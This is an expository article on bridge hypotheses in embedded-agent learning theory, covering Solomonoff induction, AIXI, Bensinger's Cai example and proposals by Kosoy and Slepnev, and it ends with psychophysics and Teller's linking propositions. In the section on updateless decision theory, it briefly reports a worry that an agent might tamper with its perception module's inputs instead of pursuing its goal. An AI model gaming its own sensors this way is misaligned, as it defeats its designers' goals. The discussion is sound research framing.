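# Bridge hypotheses linking an agent's percepts to its physical world model

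## Why a reasoner inside the world needs more than a theory of the world

A bridge hypothesis is a claim about how the states of a physical world correspond to the data that a reasoner inside that world receives. The reasoner assigns the claim a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. The idea belongs to the theory of ideal learning and took its present form among researchers on the foundations of artificial intelligence, who wanted to know how a machine that is itself a physical object should learn about the world it is part of.

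Suppose a robot has a perfect simulation of physics in memory, with the right laws and the right state for every particle in the building where it stands. The robot still could not predict what its camera will show next from the simulation alone. It could calculate the position of every particle a thirtieth of a second from now, and from these the charge on every sensor chip and the voltage in every memory cell. But the building may contain forty cameras of the same make, and the robot can't tell from the laws of physics and the particle positions which one is its own. Even if it knew which chip was its own, it would still need to know which reading corresponds to which pixel, and whether a high voltage counts as a 1 or a 0.

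The robot's percepts are the pixel values in its own internal format. The simulation is a physical hypothesis, which describes a world's laws and state but not percepts. The robot lacks a bridge rule, a mapping from states of the described world to percepts. A bridge hypothesis is a bridge rule that the robot treats as a revisable belief. Rob Bensinger (2013) makes the same point about people in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. A complete physical account of a brain that processes visual information still leaves "one last (hopefully simple!) step" to "I see blue".

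### What learning requires

The gap blocks learning as well as prediction. In Bayesian updating, a reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a probability. When a percept arrives, the reasoner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the percept under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two hypotheses start out equally probable, and the latest camera frame had a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second, the odds become three to one in favor of the first.

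If the perfect simulation is one of the learner's hypotheses, it assigns probabilities to arrangements of particles but not to the observed frame, so the learner has no likelihood to multiply its prior by. Bensinger's follow-up post, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), removes one part of the learner at a time. An agent without percepts has world-models that never change. An agent without hypotheses has sensations but no expectations. An agent with both but no bridge between them discards its data, so "it has beliefs, but it never updates them".

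Updating also needs starting probabilities, and the usual choice in this field is to favor simple hypotheses. This preference becomes exact once every hypothesis is a computer program. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it, and the simplicity prior halves the starting probability with each extra bit. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) motivates this by noting that there are $2^N$ descriptions of $N$ bits, so long explanations vastly outnumber short ones and each must get less probability. A hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts about a thousand times less probable, so it must assign about a thousand times more probability to the whole run of data to catch up.

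### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, put these pieces together into a definition of ideal prediction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print them. In the version that Soares gives, the task is to predict a stream of bits, and the procedure runs like this:

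1. List every program that prints bits one after another and never takes one back.
2. Give each program the weight $2^{-\text{length}}$.
3. When the $n$th bit arrives, delete every program that has something else in $n$th place, and every program that never prints $n$ bits at all.
4. Add up the weights of the surviving programs whose next bit is 1, and divide by the weight of all the survivors. That is the probability of a 1.

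In a simplified example with three programs, an 8-bit program prints zeros forever, a 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1, and a 13-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. The first bit is 0, which is consistent with all three. The second bit is 1, which rules out the all-zeros program even though it had the largest weight. After 0101, the alternating program still outweighs the 13-bit program by 8 to 1, so the fifth bit has probability 8/9 of being 0. If it is 1 instead, only the 13-bit program remains. Eliminating programs this way is ordinary Bayesian updating, because a deterministic program gives each observed bit a probability of either one or zero.

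Soares is careful to separate this procedure from the problem that it solves. Let $M$ be an environment, meaning a program that prints bits $M_t$, and let $A_t$ be the probability that a predictor $A$ gives to the next bit being 1. The predictor's score in that environment is

$$S_M(A)=\sum_t M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t),$$

which is zero for perfect foresight and more negative the more confidently $A$ goes wrong. The overall score is the sum of $2^{-\langle M\rangle}S_M(A)$ over all environments, where $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of $M$ in bits. So the problem has three parts: a set of possible environments, a way of scoring a predictor in each, and a distribution that fixes how much each environment counts.

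Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions of his method of induction converge to the true probabilities whenever some computable process generates the data, with a total error limited by the length of the true program. But the method's prior is not computable and can only be approximated, as Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi note in *Algorithmic probability* (2007).

Every hypothesis in this procedure is a program whose output is, by definition, a guess at the percepts, so the robot never has to look for its camera. A program that simulates the whole building and prints particle positions will almost certainly get a bit wrong early on and drop off the list, however good its physics. A program that can stay on the list simulates the building, picks out one chip in it, and prints that chip's readings in the right order. The bridge rule is part of this program's code, and its bits count toward the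 program's length like any others. But nothing marks where the physics stops and the readout begins, and the scheme doesn't give the two separate probabilities.

A predictor that sits outside the world and receives bits from it seems to need no separate theory of the readout code, since that code comes with the rest of the program. But the scheme treats the link from what the program prints to what the predictor perceives as fixed, which is a problem for a predictor inside the world.

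### Two machines and two shared tapes

The link is easiest to see in the work of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who extended Solomonoff's scheme from predicting to acting in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003) describes the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. In each cycle the agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads the percept. Part of the percept is a number, the reward, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other machine cannot reach.

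In the separated-agent model, agent and environment are distinct and only exchange signals. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, starts with a simplicity prior over environments. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that it learns by eliminating environments that become inconsistent with the history so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI's bridge rule is that the agent reads whatever symbol, 0 or 1, the environment writes on the tape. All of AIXI's hypotheses share this rule, so no percept can count for or against it. This makes it a bridge axiom. AIXI can consider any computable account of how the symbol got onto the tape, but none in which the agent reading it is one of the objects described.

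Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. It reports that AIXI is usually compared to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons, and does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) names this player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who is "playing real life". Emmy is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, is smaller than they are, and has no controller. She is an embedded reasoner, a physical part of the world she reasons about.

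Separating the agent from its environment does little harm in some cases. If dirt on the lens or a fault in the wiring garbles the robot's data in some computable way, the garbled stream is another computable environment, and AIXI can learn it. But the model cannot handle what Soares calls the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. It may take one, or it may crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very large computation to reverse a hash. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward thus depends on how hard the agent's hardware works, but in Hutter's model the environment receives only the agent's actions. An agent like AIXI might learn that the box always destroys the prizes, but it cannot represent the possibility that computing less would have saved them.

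### Naturalized induction

The missing theory has been called naturalized induction since the end of 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, set out his thoughts on the problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger turned the material into a series of posts for the forum LessWrong. The first presented naturalized induction as an open problem because the leading models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. Bensinger illustrated this with an imaginary agent, Cai, that sees coloured fields and has to guess what kind of world produces them. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), he debates an invented defender of AIXI, "channeling Yudkowsky's arguments" and adding some of his own. He argues that Solomonoff induction would be the wrong foundation for artificial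 intelligence even if somebody could compute it, because it keeps the reasoner apart from the world.

Bensinger's entry *Naturalized Induction*, on the same group's wiki, defines the task as building a learning algorithm that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. Its subproblems include finding reasonable priors for bridge hypotheses, deciding how wide the range of hypotheses should be, and working out how a reasoner should take its own existence into account.

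In January 2015 MIRI published Soares's paper, which MIRI's *New report* introduced as the fifth of six reports on its research agenda. Soares wanted to state the problem as precisely as Solomonoff did, but found that none of the three parts of Solomonoff's statement carries over directly once the learner is inside the world.

Scoring a learner against every computable environment makes little sense when the learner is part of its world, since almost none of those environments would run it. Restricting the set to worlds that do requires a definition of what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm, and Soares reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalise. The set must also contain the real world, whose physics may differ from current theory. The Standard Model looks computable to any desired precision, but Newtonian physics also once seemed to describe reality.

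A reasoner is also smaller than the world that contains it, which creates a separate problem. A time-bounded Solomonoff inductor considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps between one percept and the next. Running them all takes the inductor more than $t$ steps, so any world that contains it also takes more than $t$ steps, and the inductor gives probability zero to every world in which it exists. Even a flawless bridge hypothesis would leave this problem unsolved, because it only addresses the difference in format between percepts and the world model.

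It is unclear how to score a learner in a world that contains it. In Solomonoff's setting, the predictor has no effect on the bits it receives. An embedded reasoner can build itself a better sensor, or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict. Soares leaves open whether either of these should earn it a better score, and adds that the world can also change the learner's insides and shift the boundary between learner and world.

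Averaging the scores then requires a distribution, presumably one that favours simple worlds. But $2^{-\text{length}}$ is a distribution over programs that print percepts, and the equivalent for "possible realities", which print nothing, is far from obvious.

Researchers have since made more progress on size than on format. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the difficulty for worlds with several agents. If AIXI's environment includes another AIXI, the true environment is no longer among those AIXI considers. Reflective AIXI, an older construction from MIRI, deals with this by giving both the agent and its candidate environments access to a special kind of oracle, so that they have the same level of computational power. Wyeth and Hutter think the construction is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but note that it still assumes unbounded computation.

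Wyeth and Hutter analyse a more direct repair, joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as one sequence and applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole. They test it in a very simple environment that returns the agent's last action bit as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the percepts approaches zero, whereas the ordinary AIXI model keeps it above a fixed positive level. This result relies on an adversary choosing the actions, so nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever lead to the failure. In both constructions, percepts still arrive as ready-made symbols in a sequence, under the same bridge axiom as in Hutter's two-tape picture.

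Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in placing the agent inside its environment, with a 2012 model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's own tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions amounts to a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects more specifically that the model requires somebody to supply a distribution that already describes one's beliefs about the environment, which is what a theory of naturalized induction would have to provide.

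## What a bridge hypothesis says

In mathematical terms, a bridge rule is a conditional distribution $P(e\mid s,b)$, the probability of percept $e$ when the world is in state $s$ and rule $b$ holds. A physical hypothesis $h$ gives the other factor, $P(s\mid h)$, the probability that the world is in state $s$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all states yields the likelihood that Bayesian updating needs:

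$$P(e\mid h,b)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(e\mid s,b).$$

Suppose the robot's physical model gives an 80% chance that a certain memory cell is at high voltage. Under one bridge rule, high voltage is a 1, low voltage is a 0, and 2% of readings are wrong. The chance of perceiving a 1 is then $0.8\times 0.98+0.2\times 0.02=0.788$. Under the opposite rule, where high voltage is a 0, the chance is 0.212. If the robot then perceives a 1, the odds shift toward the first rule by a factor of about 3.7, even though both rules use the same physical model.

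### Why worlds and percepts need a translation

A type error occurs when a program tries to compare two things of different kinds, such as a date and a photograph. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* applies the term to a reasoner that checks its physics directly against its senses. The reasoner describes the universe in terms of atoms or quantum fields, but its data come in a native format such as "red-green". The mismatch also exists in the other direction, since a person can't learn about the neurons and atoms involved just by seeing red.

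Using the same words on both sides doesn't remove the mismatch. If a reasoner that sees cyan supposes that the world contains cyan tiles, the supposed cyan is a property of an object in the world, while the perceived cyan is an item of data. The claim that the perceived cyan goes with the cyan tiles is a further one, and it could be false. Using separate words only makes the difference easier to keep track of.

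A machine could get closer than that by decoding its visual field into bits, looking at its own transistors under a microscope, and finding two voltages to match with the two bit values. The only open question would be which voltage corresponds to a 1, and that is about as small as a bridge hypothesis gets. Even if the machine's data had exactly the form of the world's basic constituents, the machine could never be certain that these were basic, so it would still have to consider hypotheses about something smaller.

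*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) illustrates the problem of having too few types with TALE-SPIN, a 1976 storytelling program that could represent involuntary motion only as one character moving another. When Henry Ant fell into a river in one story, the program treated gravity as a character that had moved him there and so was in the river too. Henry had a friend nearby to pull him out, but gravity had no friends and couldn't swim, so the story ended with "Gravity drowned." Bensinger wants artificial reasoners to avoid this kind of mistake by keeping data and hypotheses as distinct types, and to connect the two with bridges so that the distinction doesn't become a belief that the mind lies outside physics.

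### Cai and the nine tiles

In Bensinger's worked example, an imaginary agent called Cai sees colours in runs of four. So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY (C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta), and it has to predict the next run.

Cai starts out believing that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change from moment to moment by fixed laws. The grid is closed and measures three tiles by three. Each tile is white, black or grey and can affect only the tiles directly above, below, left and right of it. Cai believes it is the black tile in the middle. By "believes", Bensinger means that Cai weights its predictions and selects its actions as though it lived in such a grid.

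Only four tiles touch the middle one, so all of Cai's data must come from those four. Since the colours also come in fours, Cai conjectures that their order encodes direction, with the first colour in each run coming from the south, the second from the west, the third from the north and the fourth from the east. The colours arrive in a row and the tiles form a cross, so the data don't share the layout of the surroundings, but they are orderly enough for Cai to reconstruct it.

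Hypothesis A adds a colour code, in which cyan stands for black, yellow for white and magenta for grey. The latest run, CYYY, then means a black tile to the south and white tiles on the other three sides. Cai cannot see the corners and has to infer them from the laws. Under A, the bottom row is now black, the upper-right corner is grey, and every other tile except Cai is white. The laws are these:

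- A grey tile and an adjacent white tile exchange shades. The exception is a white tile between a white one and a grey one, which turns black.
- A black tile between two white ones turns white. The exception is a black tile that also touches a third white one, which stays black.

The second exception is there to keep Cai itself black. In the second and fourth runs, the middle tile has white to the west, north and east.

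Hypothesis B has the same direction code as A and nearly the same colour code, except that a grey tile to the north looks black to Cai. This exception allows the laws to be shortened to a single line: adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, and nothing else changes. The present grid is the same as under A, except that the upper-left corner is also grey.

Applying each set of laws step by step gives a history that fits all four runs and a forecast for the fifth. The bottom row and Cai's own tile are always black, and any tile not listed in the table is white.

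| Run | Colours | Tiles under Hypothesis A | Tiles under Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | east grey | east grey |
| 2 | CYYY | upper-right corner grey | upper-right corner grey |
| 3 | CYCM | north black, east grey | north and east grey |
| 4 | CYYY | upper-right corner grey | both upper corners grey |
| 5 | forecast | north black, east grey: CYCM | west, north and east grey: CMCM |

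The two histories first differ at the third run, when cyan appears in the northern position for the first time. Under A, the northern tile really has turned black, which requires the first exception to the laws. Under B, the tile is grey, like the one to the east, and Cai perceives the north in an unusual way. The two also lead to different predictions, because under B the extra grey tile spreads to the west and Cai should see magenta there.

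Given a grey northern tile, the probability of cyan in third place is 0 under A's bridge rule and 1 under B's. B's rule also loses information, because a black tile and a grey tile to the north produce the same percept. Cai could tell them apart only by inferring from the laws which one must be there. A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics, and the prior determines how much each kind of simplicity counts.

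Both hypotheses are too simple in one respect, because a single black tile has no room for Cai's complicated computations. Either the computations happen outside the grid, as if Cai were plugged into a simulation, or the grid has a much finer structure than Cai thinks. To predict its own behaviour, Cai will eventually need hypotheses about the hardware that runs it as well as about its neighbours.

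### What a bridge can connect

The colour codes link a stimulus outside the agent to a percept. A rule of the same form can link the agent's own substrate to a percept. For example, when these neurons fire, or when these transistors are at high voltage, the agent perceives red. Nobody is born knowing such a rule. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and people learned otherwise by opening heads, looking at the tissue under a microscope, and concluding that the mesh of cells they saw does the perceiving.

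*Building Phenomenological Bridges* argues that an agent cannot have a complete description of its own hardware, because that description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. A reader objected that a quine, a program that contains and can print its own source code, avoids this regress. The reply was that a quine reproduces its code but leaves out the contents of memory, the registers and the voltages, which are what a bridge to hardware is about. The narrower claim that survived the exchange is that an agent may be able to look up any part of itself on demand, but it cannot hold a description of every part at once.

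Bridge hypotheses can also link an agent's decisions to events in the world. Decisions, like percepts, are in the agent's internal format, and a rule such as "when I decide to lift, current flows to the left motor" connects them to physical events. If an electrician swaps the left motor's leads with those of another motor, this rule becomes false, but the rules about sensors remain true. A rule can also link a decision to an expected result of the movement, such as the cup leaving the table.

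Some percepts are about the agent's own internal state, such as Bensinger's example of a sense of how much memory the agent is using. This reading is evidence about the universe because it implies that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. In his human example, a person who longs to have children could in principle infer from this longing alone that their mind evolved and that their universe has an evolutionary history. Introspection can be mistaken, as eyesight can, but an inner reading only has to correlate with states of the world to count as Bayesian evidence.

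A link can join two senses without mentioning the physical world. A footnote to *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* gives the example "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate". Isoamyl acetate is the compound that gives bananas their smell.

A reader of the same post asked whether the correct bridge would change if something destroyed part of the agent. Bensinger answered that, for an agent that can die or lose consciousness, a complete bridge hypothesis has to include the physical states that go with no data. In the formula, this means adding "nothing" to the possible values of $e$. For example, a robot flattened by a press perceives nothing with probability 1. Hutter's two-tape model does not allow this value, because the agent receives a percept in every cycle. An agent also cannot update after its own death, so it has to form the right belief about death beforehand from other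 evidence, such as what happens to similar machines.

An agent that watches other machines needs bridge hypotheses about them too. Bensinger allows these, and notes that it may sometimes be hard to tell whether such a hypothesis concerns another agent or the agent's own future self. A commenter on the earlier post suggested that personal identity is itself part of a person's bridge hypothesis. On this view, a person who believes they will still exist tomorrow is linking their expected experiences to a particular body in tomorrow's world. In 2014 Bensinger left open whether an agent's knowledge of its location belongs to the bridge or comes from somewhere else, because he did not think anyone had a settled theory of such knowledge.

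Bridge hypotheses also differ in the strength of the link they posit, which may be a correlation between a percept and a physical state or an identity between the two. They differ too in what they link percepts to. According to computationalism, what it is like to be a brain depends entirely on which computations the brain carries out, so a bridge hypothesis would link percepts to computations, whatever substrate performed them. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025) presents an argument that Solomonoff induction, which favors short programs, counts against computationalism.

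### Why a bridge axiom fails

Designers could avoid most of these uncertainties by giving the agent a bridge axiom. But no percept can count against an axiom, so the agent would have to attribute any poor fit with its percepts to its physical hypotheses.

If Cai has the colour code of Hypothesis A as an axiom, it cannot consider Hypothesis B, even if the fifth run is CMCM, exactly as B predicted. It has to explain how the western tile turned grey and the northern tile black, which A's laws don't allow, so it must look for stranger laws or a different arrangement of the hidden corners. It may well find some that work, and its predictions may become accurate again. But its model of the grid will still have a black tile where there is a grey one, and any plan that depends on that tile's shade will go wrong.

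Bensinger's main argument against axioms is that designers are not infinitely confident about how a machine's perceptual states arise from physics, and they cannot give the machine a justified certainty that they lack by making it stubborn. An axiom also has to name something in the world, such as a voltage or a quantum field, so it commits the machine to a physics in which that thing exists. Soares considers this kind of commitment a handicap if artificial agents are ever to know more science than their programmers. In a comment on his post, Bensinger imagines someone building such a machine at the turn of the twentieth century, who might have thought it safe to let it think only in terms of configurations of atoms.

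Even an axiom that starts out true can become false if an engineer replaces the camera with one that sends its pixels in another order, or moves part of the machine's visual processing to new hardware. The machine has no way to find this out. This problem matters most for machines that can modify themselves.

A commenter called V_V doubted that the starting point matters so much. People begin with an intuitive separation of mind from body, and many revise it given enough evidence. Even people who say they believe in supernatural souls generally accept, when they make decisions, that drugs, injuries and illness can change how a person thinks. V_V argued that a capable enough learner would likewise come to include a model of itself in its model of the world. Bensinger agreed that indirect fixes might work and that, if they did, nobody would have to abandon Solomonoff induction, but he was not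 confident that a single fix would cover everything an agent needs to know about the physical conditions for its own computations. The human example also gives less support to axioms than it seems to, because people could revise the separation of mind from body only because they held it as a hypothesis, and evidence can't change an axiom.

A machine can treat bridge rules as hypotheses without considering every possible rule. A commenter posting as kokotajlod worried that a machine restricted to theories resembling modern physics could never discover that our universe was a simulation run from a universe with quite different rules. Bensinger replied that a naturalized reasoner should in principle be able to consider anything a person can, with a tiny prior probability for the odder ideas. But he suspected that the builders of a real system would have to leave some ideas out, because people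 must be able to write down its prior and check it. The same presumably applies to bridge rules. A prior that leaves out most of them gives the excluded rules probability zero, and to that extent it works like an axiom, so the choice between axioms and hypotheses becomes a choice of how many alternatives to admit.

### Whether a reasoner can do without bridges

Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". They permanently divide beliefs into two categories, and a designer who puts the division in the wrong place, or sets the wrong penalty for complexity on one side of it, will distort what the machine learns.

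Alex Flint doubted that there is a line between the inside and outside of an agent. If perceiving and computing are physical processes like any other, "inside the agent" needs a definition. Flint's test case is an AI made of gears and pulleys. An observer may find it useful to describe some of the turning gears as an optimization routine, but the boundary around that routine is part of the observer's description and corresponds to nothing in the machinery.

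Another commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued that bridges are a convenience. Cai could write Hypotheses A and B as computer programs that forecast its colours, with or without a separate bridging step. On this view, two programs that make the same forecasts in all circumstances are the same hypothesis, and their internal layout affects only speed. This is right about forecasting, and Solomonoff's programs already work this way. But a merged program has no identifiable part that describes the world, so Cai could not keep its laws and replace only its colour code when it gets a new sensor, or want anything about the tiles as distinct from the colours.

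Two proposals from the same period tried to do without the separate term and still describe an agent inside its world. Vanessa Kosoy, who posted as Squark, presented one in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014). It begins with an "innate model", a rough description of the universe that already includes the agent. This might be a computer with certain registers marked as sensory, whose contents the model leaves open, or a cellular automaton in which a certain group of cells is the agent. Kosoy's reason for starting there is that nobody can program a machine without at least a guess at how it works. The agent trusts the model only for a while. Each hypothesis $H$ about the history of the universe gets the weight

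$$2^{-L(H)}\left(1-e^{-T(H)/\tau}\right),$$

where $L(H)$ is its length in bits, $T(H)$ is how long it stays compatible with the innate model, and $\tau$ is the time for which the designer expects the innate model to hold. A hypothesis that contradicts the innate model from the first moment gets no weight, and one that never contradicts it keeps the full simplicity weight. With $\tau$ at 1,000 steps, a hypothesis that breaks away after 10 steps keeps about 1% of its weight, the same penalty as six or seven extra bits of length.

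This scheme still has bridge rules. They are part of the innate model, where certain registers are designated as the senses, and the formula turns that axiom into an assumption that holds only for a limited time. The scheme also needs a fixed decoding from the state of the universe to the agent's program. The results depend on both choices, and on $\tau$. Kosoy conjectured that $\tau$ has a critical value, below which an agent trusts its own workings too little to learn anything. If the innate model does not allow for the destruction of the agent's computer, the agent faces a crisis when it discovers that it is mortal, and Kosoy could not say how the crisis would end. If the model does allow for it, the agent's percepts are undefined after the destruction. Years later Kosoy returned to the bridge problem with infra-Bayesian physicalism, which derives the bridge from the physical hypothesis.

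The other proposal relies on updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a table that assigns an action to every input, by considering what would happen in all the worlds it thinks possible if its program followed that table. It does not revise its beliefs when data come in. Vladimir Slepnev explained in the comments on Bensinger's first post why he thought such an agent needs no bridge. It has a prior over whole worlds, for example a cellular automaton that contains a computer running the agent's program, and it knows its own source code. It then tries to prove statements of the form "if my program maps inputs to outputs in this way, the world turns out like that". In doing so, it would notice that certain events in the automaton behave exactly like its inputs and outputs, and so find its own transistors without any prior belief about where they are. It could also find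 several copies of itself.

A critic replied that a program with fixed inputs and outputs is still a Cartesian agent. Slepnev denied this, since the worlds in his account are not divided into agent and environment. But he acknowledged a different problem, which is that the agent's goals have to refer to the basic level of reality. A designer who wants paperclips knows what they look like but not how the universe represents them at that level. Another commenter proposed that the agent should count paperclips with a perception module and value the module's output. Slepnev answered that this brings back the question of how agents get their perceptions, along with hard puzzles about what to expect if somebody copies the module. He also feared that the agent might tamper with the module's inputs instead of making paperclips. So the agent still needs a bridge to define its goals, even though it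 no longer needs one for its beliefs. Slepnev's proofs also assume a criterion for when a piece of the world is running the agent's program, but they don't supply one.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger called updateless decision theory the only framework he knew of that might safely avoid the distinction between perceptions and hypotheses. It does so by giving up revisable hypotheses altogether, but he said he did not understand it well enough to judge whether it solves the problem.

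He defends the distinction for agents that do revise their beliefs. A world with a single physics may still be easiest to model for an agent with two kinds of representation, one that brings in new information and one that is corrected by it, just as two eyes may be better than one for looking at a single universe. He compares this to the history of ideas about the mind. People kept using separate words and models for mind and matter even as science eroded the belief that they are separate substances, and two models can both remain useful after everyone has recognised that they describe the same thing.

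This partly answers Flint's objection. Bensinger needs a distinction within the agent's software, between the data that cause updates and the beliefs that are updated, and an agent can sort its own records into these two kinds even if there is no boundary in the gears. He grants that an outside observer of the gears faces the problem Flint describes, but thinks the observer can avoid it more easily than the agent can. However, an agent that wants to know which gears it consists of is in the same position as the outside observer.

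## Earlier bridge principles in psychophysics and the philosophy of science

Scientists who study perception have been outside observers of this kind for more than a century and a half. They can measure a light or a nerve cell, and they can ask a person what the light looks like, but they need a rule to connect the measurement to the answer. Philosophers of science needed similar rules when they asked how one theory can explain another that uses different terms.

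### Fechner's two mappings

The German physicist Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics as an "exact theory of the functionally dependent relations" between the physical and psychological worlds, in the words that the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) quotes. Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) starts from Weber's law, under which the change that a person notices depends on its size relative to what is already there. Somebody who can just feel 3 grams added to 100 will need about 30 grams added to 1,000. Fechner also assumed that very small changes in sensation are proportional to the changes in stimulus that cause them. With $\beta$ for the strength of the stimulus and $\gamma$ for the strength of the sensation, the two together give

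$$d\gamma = K\,\frac{d\beta}{\beta},$$

and adding up the small changes gives

$$\gamma = k\log\frac{\beta}{\beta_0},$$

where $\beta_0$ is the threshold, the weakest stimulus that a person senses at all.

If $k$ and $\beta_0$ are 1 and logarithms are to base 10, raising the stimulus from 10 to 11 adds 0.0414 units of sensation, as does raising it from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100. Adding 10 units to a stimulus of 10 adds 0.3010 units of sensation, while adding 10 units to a stimulus of 1,000 adds only 0.0043, about a seventieth as much. At the threshold the sensation is zero, and below it the formula gives negative numbers, which Fechner interpreted as unconscious sensations.

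Fechner treated this bridge rule as a hypothesis. He wrote that mental measurement did not depend on Weber's law, and that where the law failed, another relation found by experiment could replace it. In 1957 the psychologist S. S. Stevens published data supporting a power law, under which sensation grows as the stimulus raised to an exponent that varies with the kind of stimulus.

Fechner also saw that his formula skips a step, because a stimulus acts on the body and only the bodily processes it sets off are directly connected to the sensation. He called the study of the whole path from stimulus to sensation outer psychophysics, and that of the path from bodily process to sensation inner psychophysics. In 1860, only outer psychophysics could be studied by experiment. The logarithmic law holds only approximately in outer psychophysics and fails for very weak and very strong stimuli. Fechner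 expected it to hold without exception in inner psychophysics, and blamed the failures on stimuli that did not arouse a proportional amount of activity in the body. He admitted that these were "merely opinions and expectations". In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), he acknowledged that not everyone accepted the move from outer to inner psychophysics.

Fechner's experiments could not have shown whether the logarithm belongs in $f$, the body's response to the stimulus, or in $g$, the inner bridge, because they measured only the combination $g(f(\beta))$. Fechner put it in $g$. Someone else could say that the nerves compress the signal logarithmically and that sensation is proportional to nerve activity, and this account would fit every stimulus and report just as well. Cai had the same choice between a complicated bridge and complicated laws. Separating $f$ from $g$ requires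 measuring $f(\beta)$ directly, which a robot can do much more easily than Fechner could, by putting a voltmeter on its own sensor chip.

A robot also avoids the dispute that took up much of Fechner's later work, over whether sensations have measurable sizes. His best evidence that they do came from astronomers, who had sorted stars by eye into magnitude classes that looked equally spaced in brightness. Much later measurements showed that each step corresponds to the same ratio of light intensity. So people can judge that two differences in sensation are equal, and Fechner used such judgments as his unit. Nobody has to establish that a pixel value is measurable, because it is already a number in memory.

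### Linking propositions in vision science

By the 1960s physiologists could record from single cells in the visual system, and researchers were tempted to explain what people see by what those cells do. The vision scientist Davida Teller thought many of these explanations depended on unstated rules. In *Linking Propositions*, Teller (1984) defined a linking proposition as a claim that a particular mapping, or a particular principle of mapping, holds between physiological and perceptual states.

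The psychologist G. E. Müller had listed several such rules in 1896. Under one, equal sensations go with equal processes in the body, and vice versa. Müller called them axioms, to be accepted without proof. In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley rejected nearly all of them for lack of rigour. He kept one general rule, that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person cannot tell the sensations apart, and he suspected that even this was a truism. Teller saw no need for such strictness. Some linking propositions are close to axioms and others are speculation, and she wanted scientists to write them down and find out which were which.

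Teller's analysis of Brindley's rule shows that the safety of an inference between physical states and sensations depends on its direction. The rule is that identical physical states produce identical sensations. It follows that if a person can tell two sensations apart, the physical states must differ, an inference Teller regarded as remarkably safe. The converse inference, from identical sensations to identical states, is not safe, because the visual system discards information. It has still been very useful. Lights with quite different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly alike, and this led to the insight that colour vision may depend on only a few kinds of receptor, each of which loses information about wavelength.

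Teller therefore restricted the converse to what she and Edward Pugh had called the bridge locus, the set of neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of perception. On this version, if two lights look the same, their signals must have become indistinguishable at or before the bridge locus. She knew of no case in which its careful use had led to a false conclusion, but she did not think it was logically necessary, because those neurons may have more states than there are sensations. The colour code in Cai's Hypothesis B is many-to-one in the same way.

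The weakness of unstated links shows in a standard explanation of Mach bands, the illusory light and dark stripes that people see at the ends of a gradient of brightness. Textbooks attributed them to cells in the retina, because recordings from cats had found peaks and dips in firing rates at about the right places. Teller had three reservations:

- Nobody had checked whether brightness follows these firing rates in other situations, such as isolated spots of light.
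- The experimenters recorded from one cell and moved the pattern across it, so they had to assume that a whole row of cells would respond alike.
- The retina is a long way from the bridge locus, and the explanation works only if, in Teller's phrase, "nothing mucks it up" in between.

The same textbooks used a different rule for cells in the visual cortex, which they described as detectors of whatever stimulus made them fire fastest. That rule doesn't hold generally. A receptor in the eye that is most sensitive to light of 570 nanometres isn't a detector of that light, because a bright enough light of another wavelength can produce the same response. The rule also conflicts with the Mach band explanation, in which every level of firing stands for a level of brightness. Teller proposed that papers include a paragraph or two stating the links they assume and the range over which those links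 are supposed to hold.

Teller's criticisms apply to a robot almost unchanged. A voltage on the sensor chip may track a pixel value perfectly until somebody changes the compression software between them. But a robot's designers can find its bridge locus, the place in memory from which the learning algorithm reads its data, whereas Teller did not know where the corresponding place in a human brain was.

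### Bridge laws between theories

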